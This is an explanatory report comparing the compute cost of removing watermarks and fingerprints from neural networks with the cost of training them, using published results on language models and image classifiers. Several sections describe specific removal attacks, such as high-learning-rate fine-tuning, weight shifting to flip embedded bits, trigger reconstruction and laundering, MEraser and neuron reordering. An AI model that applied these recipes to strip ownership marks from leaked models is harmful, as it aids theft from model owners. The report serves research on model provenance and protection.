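# The cost of removing a watermark from a neural network, compared with the cost of training it, as models grow

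## Marks in model weights and what it means to remove one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights start out random. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error in the outputs, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the network performs well. Large language models need a great deal of computation to train. Training LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023, took 23 days on 2,048 A100 graphics processors and used 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024). The trained model is stored as a file, so anyone who obtains a copy of the file has the model.

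People sometimes leak models or reuse them without credit. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model and that an employee of a partner firm had leaked it. Later that year a team released Llama3-V without disclosing that they had derived it from another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, and withdrew it once outsiders noticed. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, cite both cases as reasons why owners want a way to recognise their own work.

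A mark is any signal in a model's weights or behaviour that lets the owner identify a copy of the model. It gives the owner evidence after the model has been copied, but does not prevent copying. The evidence is only as good as the mark's ability to survive changes made to the copy.

### What people do to released weights

People usually modify a model after its release. Fine-tuning is a short run of further training on a small or specialised dataset, such as worked maths problems. Continued training uses broad data and usually runs longer. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small extra matrices alongside them.

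Other changes need little or no training. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, commonly 8 or 4 bits, to save memory. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and merging combines the weights of several related models into one. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and the trending models on Hugging Face, and named quantization, pruning, merging and fine-tuning as the four main changes users make to open models.

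### Three kinds of mark

To make a trigger fingerprint, the owner picks some secret inputs and trains the model to give a fixed answer to them. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* uses ten secret prompts, built from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random vocabulary items, and trains the model to answer all of them with ハリネズミ, Japanese for "hedgehog". The training set also includes five ordinary instructions per secret prompt, to keep the model from producing nonsense. Inserting the fingerprint into the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with these sixty examples takes under a minute on a single A100.

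To check a suspect model, the owner sends the prompts and looks for hedgehogs. This takes only the model's answers, so it works even when the suspect sits behind a paid interface and nobody outside can see the weights. (A second variant of the recipe trains only the model's token embeddings and a small add-on network, and checking that one does require the suspect's weights.)

A text watermark biases everything the model writes, not just its replies to secret prompts. The best-known scheme, by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, is normally in the code that picks each next token, outside the weights. A keyed hash of the preceding token splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the code raises the scores of the green tokens. Someone with the key can detect the watermark by checking whether a passage has more green tokens than expected by chance.

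A thief who has the weights can write new sampling code that leaves the bias out. Chenchen Gu and colleagues got around this by training a model to imitate watermarked output, which puts the preference for green tokens into the weights themselves. Gloaguen and colleagues did this to Llama 2 7B. Before anyone altered the model, the detector flagged 99% of its 200-token samples, at a threshold that also flags 5% of unmarked text. The verifier needs the key and some of the model's text, which can be found anywhere, so nobody has to query the suspect model.

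Some text watermarks take a little more computation to verify. GaussMark, by Adam Block, Ayush Sekhari and Alexander Rakhlin, adds random noise to a chosen weight matrix. To detect it, the verifier runs the text forwards and partly backwards through a model, but still doesn't need the suspect's weights.

An intrinsic fingerprint arises from ordinary training, without anyone inserting it. Random initialisation and a long training run give a network weights that an independent run would not reproduce. The owner can use these weights to identify the model, even if it was released before anyone thought of marking it. The obvious test is to measure the distance between two sets of weights, but it works badly. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, three unrelated models of the same size lay 115 to 145 units from Llama 2 7B and most of its fine-tuned descendants lay under 10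 units away, but one descendant, the maths model Llemma, lay 189 units away.

HuRef, which Xu and colleagues treat as representative of intrinsic methods, compares quantities computed from the attention and feed-forward matrices. These quantities stay the same when someone reorders the hidden units, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's outputs. HuRef requires the suspect model's weights, but other intrinsic methods need less access. SeedPrints, for instance, uses token preferences that come from the model's random initialization and appear in its output probabilities.

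An older type of inserted mark comes from work on image classifiers. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) divides the early schemes into those that train a network on trigger examples and those that write a string of bits directly into the parameters. Reading the bits back requires the weights, so the owner can't easily check for them if a thief only sells access to the model. The same mark may be called a backdoor watermark in one paper and a fingerprint in another, and Xu and colleagues group trigger fingerprints and weight-encoded bits together as "invasive fingerprinting". This report uses "mark" for all of them.

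### When a mark counts as removed

*SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a large comparison of marking schemes for image classifiers, defines removal through a game between an owner and an attacker. The game starts with two well-trained, unmarked networks.

1. The owner takes the first network and inserts a mark with a secret key.
2. The attacker receives the marked network and turns it into a new one.
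3. A coin toss decides whether the owner now sees the attacker's network or the second, untouched one.
4. The owner runs the check with the key and says which of the two it is.

The attacker succeeds if the owner does no better than chance, within a small margin, at telling whether the network is marked. A network that outputs noise would also meet this condition, so the attacker's network must still be well trained. Lukas and colleagues allow its test accuracy to fall at most five percentage points below that of the marked original.

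The five-point limit on lost accuracy can be generous. The source models scored 94.20% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 75.48% on the much larger ImageNet. Losing five points would nearly double the CIFAR-10 error rate, from 5.8% to 10.8%, but would raise the ImageNet error rate by about a fifth. A thief might not accept the weakened CIFAR-10 model as nearly as good as the original, and a stricter limit could make removal more expensive. Most of the successful attacks in the experiments lost well under five points, so the choice of limit affects the results less than it could have.

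The first condition also depends on the detection threshold. Each scheme's threshold was set by testing 100 secret keys on 20 to 30 unmarked networks, so that an unmarked network would exceed it about 5% of the time. For one scheme, which trains the network to give random labels to a hundred abstract images, the threshold was 15% of the labels on CIFAR-10 and 0.66% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, then, the mark is still detected if one label out of the hundred survives. To remove a mark of this kind, an attacker has to reduce the share of matching labels nearly to chance.

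*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) applies the same two conditions to language models. The attacker must return a model that the detector no longer recognises and whose loss of quality stays under a set bound. But language-model papers have no agreed equivalent of the five points. Gloaguen and colleagues report perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a second language model, alongside the detection rate at 5% false positives. Other papers use benchmark scores. Two claims of "removal" from different papers may therefore allow quite different amounts of damage, in which case their cost figures are not directly comparable.

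Someone running a stolen model can suppress a trigger fingerprint without changing any weights, by filtering the model's answers or adding instructions that steer it away from odd replies. Xu and colleagues count this as removal at inference time, but the mark is still in the file, and anyone who later runs the file without these measures will find it. The expense also recurs with every query, so it does not fit a comparison with the cost of a training run.

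### The attacker, and accidents

In most of this literature, the attacker has the weights but not the key. *REFIT* (2019), an early removal method for image classifiers, assumes an attacker who does not know which marking scheme the owner used and whose fine-tuning dataset is much smaller than the owner's. Lukas and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the scheme but not its settings, and who has labels for at most a third of the data.

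Both papers limit the attacker's data because an attacker with enough of it could train a good network and would have little reason to risk stealing one. This argument suited image classifiers, for which labels were scarce. It applies less well to language models, since large collections of web text are free to download. For language models the scarce resource is computation, so the attacker worth worrying about has some text, a modest number of processors and no prospect of matching the owner's training run.

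Marks can also disappear without an attacker. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, merging and even a changed system prompt as changes that can weaken existing fingerprints. Gloaguen and colleagues call a mark's resistance to such everyday changes durability, and found that it varies greatly with the change. Quantization to 4 bits left the distilled green-list watermark practically intact, but full fine-tuning on general web text defeated every scheme they tried.

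Whether the hedgehog fingerprint survives fine-tuning may depend on how it was inserted. Its inventors reported that it survived in every case. In *EverTracer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, the same kind of fingerprint fell to a 0% success rate on Llama 2 and Llama 3 after further fine-tuning. The results don't quite contradict each other, because the later test inserted the fingerprint with LoRA instead of training all the weights, and *EverTracer* itself offers this as a possible explanation. An owner can therefore learn little about a fingerprint inserted one way from tests of the same fingerprint inserted another way.

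Xu and colleagues reserve the word "removal" for techniques designed for the purpose. Their main example is MEraser, which first fine-tunes the model on deliberately mismatched data to break the link between trigger and answer, then on clean data to repair the model. The distinction between deliberate removal and accidental loss makes sense, but accidental loss can set an upper limit on the cost of removal. If an ordinary fine-tuning run erases a mark and leaves a useful model, anyone who wants the mark gone need spend no more than that run cost. Surviving ordinary fine-tuning doesn't set a lower limit, because someone trying to remove a mark may still succeed quickly even if it has survived a hundred such runs.

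### Why cost became the yardstick

No mark can survive every attacker, because one with unlimited computation and data can ignore the stolen network and train a clean one. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) point this out in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, one of the first formal treatments. The new network is accurate and unmarked, so every scheme fails under any definition that counts it as a successful removal. Adi and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the attacker's running time, as cryptographers usually do, and note that one could limit access to data instead. Christ and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the attacker is uncertain about what ideal text looks like.

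Their definition of persistence does more than limit the attacker's time. Suppose an attacker produces an accurate, unmarked network in a given time. The mark still counts as persistent if the same procedure, starting from any other network, would have produced an equally accurate one in the same time. The attacker then gained nothing from the stolen weights and has in effect trained a new model, so the owner has lost nothing that the mark was supposed to protect.

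The cost of removing a watermark is meaningful only when compared with the cost of training the model. A thief who can remove the mark for a thousandth of the training cost has a nearly free model, while one who must spend as much as the owner did gains little beyond the owner's know-how. Lukas and colleagues call an attack efficient when it needs few resources compared with retraining, and fast when it takes under 25% of the original training time. They set no limit on the attacker's computation, but they time the attacks and leave readers to judge which are practical.

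A quarter of the training time is a lenient limit for an attack meant to use little computation, and it allows far more computation on a large model than on a small one. The ImageNet classifier took about 100 hours to train on one graphics processor, so a quarter is about a day on that processor. A quarter of LLaMA's training run is nearly 12,000 processor-days, which would deter most thieves. If removal took the same share of training time at every size, marks would protect large models better than small ones, because removing them would take more computation as models grow.

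There is no obvious reason for removal to require the same share of the training computation as networks grow. Inserting the hedgehog took sixty examples and a minute, on a model trained on trillions of tokens, and it would be odd if removing it had to take a fixed fraction of the training computation. But what a larger network has learned might be harder to erase, or the network might need more careful repair afterwards. Does the share fall as networks grow, and if so, how far?

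## How the removal-to-training cost ratio is calculated

Researchers usually measure the computation in a training run by counting floating-point operations, each a single multiplication or addition. This count depends almost entirely on the size of the network and the amount of text it processes, whereas processor-hours also depend on the hardware and how well the programmer used it. The operation count is therefore suited to comparing an owner's training run with a thief's removal run, even if they used different machines.

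### Six operations per parameter per token

When a language model processes a token, it multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. This forward pass takes two operations per weight, or about 2N per token for a dense model, which uses all N of its parameters on every token. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change if each weight changed. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about 6N operations per token.

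*LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (Ko, 2025) explains why the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. Each layer performs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two of the same size in the backward pass. One sends the error to the layer below, and the other computes the changes to the layer's own weights.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. This formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in its context, which adds a fraction roughly equal to the context length divided by (12 × the model's width). For a model that is 4,096 numbers wide and reads 4,096 tokens at a time, that is about 8%. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) reports a more detailed count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, with totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times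 6ND.

They also counted the embedding weights, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left those out. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. Either convention works for the cost ratio if the same one is used for both the thief's run and the owner's run.

### The ratio

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights by the same procedure as the original training, so R tokens of it cost about 6NR operations. Dividing one cost by the other gives the removal cost ratio:

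6NR / 6ND = R / D

The number of parameters cancels out of the ratio because every token passes through the same weights in both runs. The ratio is therefore the number of tokens the thief processes divided by the number the owner processed.

Suppose an owner trains a model on 2 trillion tokens, and a thief tries to remove its watermark by fine-tuning the model for one pass over 900 samples of 512 tokens each. R is then 900 × 512 = 460,800 tokens, and the ratio of R to the training tokens is about 2.3 in 10 million.

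The 900 samples come from *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used 300 to erase a trigger fingerprint and 600 to repair the model afterwards. The 512 tokens per sample are an assumption, and the single pass is a simplification. *MEraser* went through the erasing samples 5 to 50 times and the repair samples 5 to 10 times, which makes 4,500 to 21,000 sample passes. At 512 tokens each, the ratio is 1.2 to 5.4 in a million. Counting each sample only once would understate the ratio by a factor of 5 to 23, though it is tiny either way.

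D must also include every pass over the training data, since people who train image classifiers normally make more than one. For classifiers, D is the number of images processed instead of tokens. If the owner made 90 passes over a dataset and the thief makes 10 passes over a third of it, the ratio is about 3.7%.

### Three ways the ratio can change with size

Model size can affect the ratio R/D even though N does not appear in it. Owners may choose D to suit the size of the model, and larger models may need a larger R.

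Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and training tokens. They concluded that the two should grow in proportion. They estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with a trillion on 21.2 trillion.

The figure of about 20 tokens per parameter is less settled than the proportionality. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports the best results between 20 and 30, while *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) finds an optimum of 10 to 12, with no clear trend as computation grows. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups have confirmed the proportionality and that better data may require fewer tokens per parameter. A different constant would multiply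 the ratio by the same factor at every model size, without changing how fast it falls.

If D = 20N and R is the same for every model, the ratio is R/(20N), so it falls as 1/N. Training takes 6N × 20N = 120N² operations, so the ratio also falls as one over the square root of the training computation. A model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much computation to train, and the ratio drops to a tenth.

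Removing a watermark from a larger model might take more tokens. If R grows as N^b, the ratio changes as N^(b − 1). If b is 0.5, for example, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the ratio by a factor of about 3.2, compared with 10 if R is constant. The ratio stays constant if b is 1 and rises if b is greater than 1. The formula doesn't determine b, so b has to be measured in experiments on models of several sizes.

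If removal instead took a fixed share of the original training, say 1% of D, the ratio would be 1% at every size.

All three cases in the table start with a removal run of 1 million tokens on a model with 1 billion parameters. The ratios are in parts per million.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Ratio if R is constant | Ratio if R grows as √N | Ratio if R is a fixed share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
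| 1 billion | 20 billion | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 5 | 16 | 50 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.05 | 1.6 | 50 |

The square root depends on the owner following Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended putting most extra computation into parameters, with D growing only as computation to the power 0.27. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, a hundredfold increase in training computation would cut the ratio by a factor of 3.5 if R stayed constant.

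### Why training tokens matter more than parameters

Developers have often trained models of different sizes on about the same amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues list GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, as trained on 300 billion tokens each, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, as trained on 270 billion. A removal run of 1 million tokens would take 3.3 parts per million of the training computation for GPT-3 and Gopher, and 3.7 for Megatron-Turing NLG. With R constant at 1 million tokens, tripling the parameters from GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG would not lower the ratio.

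Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their rule, has only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The same removal run would take 0.7 parts per million of its training computation. Chinchilla and Gopher used the same amount of training computation, so the gap between their ratios comes from the number of training tokens, not from model size or total computation.

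If a researcher tests removal on a family of models trained on the same text and finds that R is the same for each, the ratio will be the same too. This doesn't mean that the ratio would stay the same in models whose training data grew with their size. If the ratio falls across models trained on the same text, R must be falling.

### The absolute cost still rises

The ratio can fall even as removal takes more computation. The thief needs 6NR operations, which increases with N even if R is constant. In the table's constant case, removal takes 6 × 10¹⁵ operations on the smallest model and a thousand times as many on the largest. The ratio falls because training the largest model takes a million times as many operations as training the smallest.

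The ratio also leaves out memory requirements. Fine-tuning all the weights usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the model, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, because the processors must also hold the gradients and other working values for every weight. Somebody with one graphics card may therefore be unable to fine-tune a very large model, even if the job needs few operations.

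### What changes the thief's side of the count

LoRA reduces the computation per token because it keeps the original weights fixed and so skips the multiplication that computes changes to them. The small matrices it adds need little computation. *DATE-LM* (2025) therefore treats LoRA's backward pass as needing no more computation than its forward pass, which gives about 4N operations per token instead of 6N. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines Lab's results, likewise puts LoRA at about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. The removal-to-training ratio then becomes roughly two thirds of R/D. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, so their range falls to between 0.8 and 3.6 in a million.

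A method that uses fewer operations can still take longer. Ko timed a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on an A100 processor, with four sequences of 512 tokens at once. The forward and backward passes took 222 milliseconds with LoRA and 177 with full fine-tuning. Ko attributes the delay to LoRA's added matrices, which the processor handles one after another, and argues that a model must be very large before the saved operations outweigh this delay. The method with the lower ratio in operations can therefore have the higher ratio in hours.

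LoRA could also change R. Thinking Machines Lab found that on small and medium datasets, LoRA learns as much from each sample as full fine-tuning does, but it becomes less efficient when the data exceed the capacity of the added matrices. Those experiments measured how well models learned new material, which may be a poor predictor of how quickly they lose a watermark.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights. N in the cost formula then means the parameters active for each token, and it still cancels if the same number are active during training and removal. Mixing total and active counts causes large errors. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, using the total for removal and the active count for training would inflate the ratio twentyfold. Hoffmann and colleagues derived their rule from dense models, so the 1/N case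 doesn't carry over directly to mixture-of-experts models.

N doesn't cancel when the thief trains a new network to copy the stolen one's outputs, a method that Lukas and colleagues classify as model extraction. Running the stolen model takes 2N operations per token and training a copy with M parameters takes 6M, so the ratio is (2N + 6M)R / 6ND. If the copy is as large as the original, this is a third more than R/D, and R may be very large because the copy is trained from scratch.

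Some attacks need no training, so R and the ratio are both zero. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that inserts groups of dummy neurons into the network. These leave its outputs unchanged but stop the owner's check from reading a mark in the weights or internal activations. Editing the file takes some computation, which R/D doesn't include. An owner who still has the original marked model can detect and remove the dummy neurons and recover the mark, so a ratio of zero doesn't mean the mark is permanently gone.

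R should include failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the number of passes and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, to suit each fingerprint. They could check whether the fingerprint was gone because they had the triggers. A thief without the key has to guess when to stop, or keep going to be safe and then do more repair. Even so, twenty full fine-tuning runs, each with an R of 5.4 in a million, would bring the total R to only about 1 in 10,000. The thief can also lower R for each model by training one erasing adapter and reusing it on several marked models, as Zhang and colleagues did.

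R also includes repair, because an attack that leaves the model without its abilities doesn't count as removal. In Zhang and colleagues' settings, repair accounts for two thirds of the sample passes at the low end of the range and under a third at the high end. A thief who accepts a weaker model can shorten the repair.

### What belongs in the owner's cost

The simplest denominator is the computation used in the owner's final training run. Including earlier experiments, such as the roughly 400 models trained before Chinchilla, would make the ratio smaller. But Hoffmann and colleagues published their findings, so someone training a similar model later wouldn't have to repeat those experiments. Since the ratio is meant to show how much computation theft saves, the best denominator is the computation the thief would otherwise need to get an equivalent model. That includes unpublished experiments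 only if the thief would have to redo them.

Post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, usually changes the total less. According to Thinking Machines Lab, it uses smaller datasets than the tens of trillions of tokens behind today's leading models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, takes more computation per token because the model must first write the text it learns from. This adds 2N operations per token to the usual 6N. By Thinking Machines Lab's count, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million of its own answers. If each answer were 5,000 tokens long, writing and training on them would take as many operations as ordinary training on about 35 billion tokens, or 0.2% of a 20-trillion-token run. The share would be larger for a developer who relies more heavily on reinforcement learning.

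The choice of denominator matters most when the owner started from someone else's open model. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model on 1 billion tokens and watermarks the result, and a thief removes the watermark using 10 million tokens. The appropriate ratio is 1%, because the thief could have downloaded the open model legally and so avoids only the cost of the company's fine-tuning. Dividing instead by the 2 trillion tokens used to train the open model would give 0.0005%.

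### The cut-offs in published work

Lukas and colleagues use running times on ImageNet to classify an attack as fast if it takes up to 25% of the original training time, medium if it takes up to 75%, and slow if it takes longer. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who spends less than 10% of the original training cost and keeps over 90% of the model's baseline accuracy. Yan and colleagues set the loosest limit, a ratio of 1, which means removal should not use more resources than training from scratch. They add that an attacker would rather avoid training altogether.

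These cut-offs differ in size, purpose and units. Lukas and colleagues use theirs only as labels, whereas the other two describe what a realistic attacker would be willing to spend. Lukas and colleagues also measure in hours, so a LoRA attack could look slower by their standard than its operation count suggests.

For language models, all of these limits are too loose to distinguish attacks that need little compute from those that need a lot. A tenth of a 2-trillion-token training run is 200 billion tokens, nearly 19,000 times as many as the longest run in the MEraser example. A quarter is 500 billion, more than GPT-3 or Gopher was trained on. The limits are more informative for image classifiers, where an attack that trains a copy from scratch can take about as long as the owner's training run.

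## Measured removal costs in image classifiers

Researchers first measured the cost of removing watermarks in image classifiers. These networks took so little compute to train that one group could train dozens, watermark each differently and try many attacks. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2021, and the networks are tiny by today's standards.

The largest comparison is by Lukas and colleagues, who surveyed 29 possible attacks and tested eleven watermarking schemes. They timed everything on a single Tesla P100 graphics processor. Without a watermark, a CIFAR-10 classifier took about one hour to train and an ImageNet classifier about 100 hours. At the cloud price of $0.43 an hour, training the ImageNet model cost about $43.

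### No scheme survived every attack

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who chose the best attack for each scheme could remove any of the eleven marks while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, removal lowered accuracy by up to two points for ten of the schemes and by three points for the other. That scheme, by Jia, Choquette-Choo and Papernot, trains the network to represent marked and ordinary images in similar ways, so that an attack on the mark also harms performance on ordinary images.

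No single attack removed every mark on both datasets. Transfer learning, which retrains a network built for another task, removed every mark except DAWN on CIFAR-10, according to the results table in Lukas and colleagues' paper. Their text says it removed them all. DAWN is unusual because the owner's server returns false labels for 1 or 2% of queries, and the mark enters a network's weights only when somebody trains a copy on those answers. Transfer learning combined with label smoothing, which trains the copy on less confident labels, removed all eleven marks on both datasets.

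### Why the ratio did not fall

The removal attacks took similar shares of the training time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even though training took a hundred times as long on ImageNet. If removal needed a fixed amount of computation, its share should have been about a hundred times smaller on ImageNet.

This is weak evidence against a falling ratio, because the design of the experiment largely fixed the result. For attacks that modify the weights, Lukas and colleagues gave the attacker a third of the training images on both datasets and set the number of passes in advance. Fine-pruning, for example, ran for ten passes on CIFAR-10 (about 170,000 images) and five on ImageNet (about 2.1 million). The ImageNet attack processed nearly 13 times as many images because the attacker had more images, and nobody checked whether fewer would have removed the watermark. If the owner trains for a fixed number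 of passes, five passes over a third of the data are the same fraction of the training for any size of dataset.

Insertion time did fall relative to training time. On CIFAR-10, inserting a watermark took up to 20% of the training time, or 12 minutes. On ImageNet, the slowest scheme took about 1.6%, or a little over an hour and a half. Insertion time therefore grew about eightfold while training time grew a hundredfold.

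A likely reason is that insertion usually stopped once the network had learned the mark. Lukas and colleagues checked progress every 200 batches for several schemes on ImageNet and ended the run when progress levelled off. The Jia mark needed about 100,000 images, or 8% of one pass through ImageNet. Removal might show a similar fall if the attacker could tell when to stop.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of model size. The ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, has about 26 million parameters, fewer than the roughly 36 million in the CIFAR-10 network, a Wide ResNet-28-10. The two experiments also differ in architecture, image resolution, number of classes and amount of data.

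Removal may have been harder on ImageNet. An attack based on strong regularisation removed five of the eleven marks on CIFAR-10 but only two on ImageNet, although it had fewer passes there. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet task and model are more complex and that attacks reduce accuracy more. If so, R would rise with the difficulty of the task, but these experiments can't show how fast.

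### How attacks on the weights work

Most of the marks in these studies are trigger fingerprints. A network with spare capacity can memorise a hundred unusual images and their assigned labels without getting worse at its main task. Attacks on the weights are meant to erase what the network memorised and keep the rest intact.

Pruning tries to remove a watermark by deleting neurons that ordinary images rarely activate, but it fails because the mark and the main task share neurons. *REFIT* removed 98.4% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 90.7%, yet the network still gave the owner's labels for 65% of the trigger images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 53.3%, and the network still gave the owner's labels for 71% of the trigger images.

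Fine-pruning follows pruning with fine-tuning to recover the lost accuracy. The fine-tuning seems to account for nearly all of the method's effect. When *REFIT* compared fine-pruning with plain fine-tuning at the same learning rates, using a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training data, fine-pruning reached 91.1% accuracy and plain fine-tuning reached 90.8%. On CIFAR-100, plain fine-tuning was slightly more accurate.

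Fine-tuning removes a watermark by overwriting it. The attacker's images don't include the triggers, so the new training doesn't reinforce the model's old answers to them. Several early papers nevertheless concluded that watermarks survive fine-tuning, even when the attacker has all the owner's ordinary training data. In one of these papers, Adi and colleagues fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the initial rate in the original training.

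*REFIT* traced the failure to the learning rate. Its experiment started with a very low rate and doubled it every 20 passes. The watermark barely changed at rates around 0.001, and the network lost most of it only at rates well above 0.005. With a starting rate of about 0.05 and 80% of the training data, fine-tuning removed all four kinds of watermark tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and left the networks slightly more accurate than the watermarked originals.

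The higher learning rate made a failed attack succeed, and a pass over the data takes the same computation at any learning rate. This is a good reason to distrust claims that a watermark takes a lot of computation to remove when they rest on poorly tuned attacks.

Regularisation followed by repair moves the weights even further. Lukas and colleagues applied weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, at a hundred times its usual strength. This lowers accuracy, and ordinary fine-tuning then restores it to about its earlier level with a different set of weights. The method was designed to remove trigger fingerprints, but it often weakened them without bringing them below the detection threshold.

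Marks written directly into the weights need a different approach. In a scheme by Uchida and colleagues, the owner averages the filters of one convolutional layer and multiplies the average, W̄, by a secret random matrix. Each positive result is a 1 and each negative result a 0. Of the attacks that modify weights, only weight shifting, which Lukas and colleagues designed for the purpose, removed this mark. It subtracts a multiple λ of the average from every filter:

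new filter = old filter − λW̄

The new average is (1 − λ)W̄. On ImageNet, λ was 1.3, so the average became −0.3W̄ and every bit flipped. Five passes of fine-tuning restored the accuracy. An owner who knew about the attack could look for the inverted string, though the fine-tuning might have scrambled it. A faster attack works on DeepSigns, which stores bits in the activations of a hidden layer. Reordering the neurons removes that mark in almost no time.

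### Removing a mark with little data

An attacker with a third of ImageNet has over 400,000 labelled images. Other groups tested how little data an attacker needs. Fine-tuning on a small dataset at a high learning rate removes the watermark but also makes the model worse at its main task. In *REFIT*, basic fine-tuning with 20% of the CIFAR-100 training data lowered accuracy by two to six points, depending on the watermark.

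*REFIT* adds two remedies. One is elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, θᵢ* is the value of a weight in the stolen network, θᵢ is that weight's current value, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the network's outputs on ordinary images depend on the weight. The penalty keeps weights that matter for the main task close to their original values and lets the others move freely. The other remedy is to download unlabelled images and label them with the stolen network.

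The remedies helped most on the hardest task, a version of ImageNet with small images and half of the classes. With 10% of the data, basic fine-tuning cut the accuracy of one watermarked network from 60.3% to 51.1%, while both remedies together kept it at 56.8%. Getting back to 60.0% took half of the data. Training from scratch on 10% of the data gave only 36.1%, so starting from the stolen weights was a large advantage.

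An attacker can remove a watermark without any labelled images, but the loss of accuracy depends on the watermark. On the two CIFAR datasets, the loss ranged from 0.3 to 6.6 points, even with the better of two sources of unlabelled images.

In *Neural Network Laundering*, Aiken, Kim and Woo (2020) first reconstruct the trigger. For each class, they search for the smallest change that pushes ordinary images into that class, because a trigger lets an unusually small change do this. They then reset the neurons that respond much more strongly to the reconstructed trigger than to ordinary images. Finally, they retrain the network on correctly labelled images that carry the reconstructed trigger.

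On CIFAR-10, removal worked with 0.6% of the training data, a few dozen images per class. When the watermark was a visible pattern on the image, removal reduced the model's accuracy from 90.2% to 87.7% and the trigger's success rate from 100% to 1.4%. The reconstructed triggers looked nothing like the real ones, but they activated enough of the same neurons for the removal to work.

Aiken and colleagues had more trouble removing marks made of unrelated images, such as a handwritten digit that the network must call an airplane. They counted this kind of mark as removed when the network gave the owner's answer less than 52% of the time, because an unmarked network sometimes gave it that often during training. One round of laundering lowered the rate to 16%, low enough to pass a stricter test, but the rate fluctuated widely over further rounds.

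*Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents WILD, a method that works without looking for the trigger. It covers random rectangles of each training image with noise and trains the network to process the damaged and intact versions alike. A network trained this way should also ignore a small patch that the owner added. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 data, the method brought all the marks below 20% and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 points. With 10% it was less reliable, and one variant left 97% of a pattern mark in place.

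The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10, using watermarks built from a hundred abstract images that Adi and colleagues published. The papers use different networks and label assignments, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Method | Share of training data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mark remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *REFIT*, basic fine-tuning | 20% | 93.6% | 91.2% | under 20% |
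| *REFIT*, with unlabelled images | 20% | 93.6% | 92.4% | under 20% |
| Liu and colleagues, one variant | 10% | 91.7% | 87.3% | 18% |
| Liu and colleagues, same variant | 20% | 91.7% | 88.9% | 16% |
| Aiken and colleagues, mark added after training | 10.8% | 91.6% | 88.3% | 7% |
| Aiken and colleagues, mark present from the start | 10.8% | 91.9% | 84.7% | 7% |

The last row shows a loss of seven points, which would count as a failure under the five-point limit that Lukas and colleagues set.

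Liu and colleagues also ran *REFIT* themselves and got much worse results. With 20% of the data, their best attempt left 22% of the abstract-image mark in place, with an accuracy of 87.5%. They used a different network, a different optimiser and learning rates no higher than 0.005, so the worse results may be due more to the tuning than to the method.

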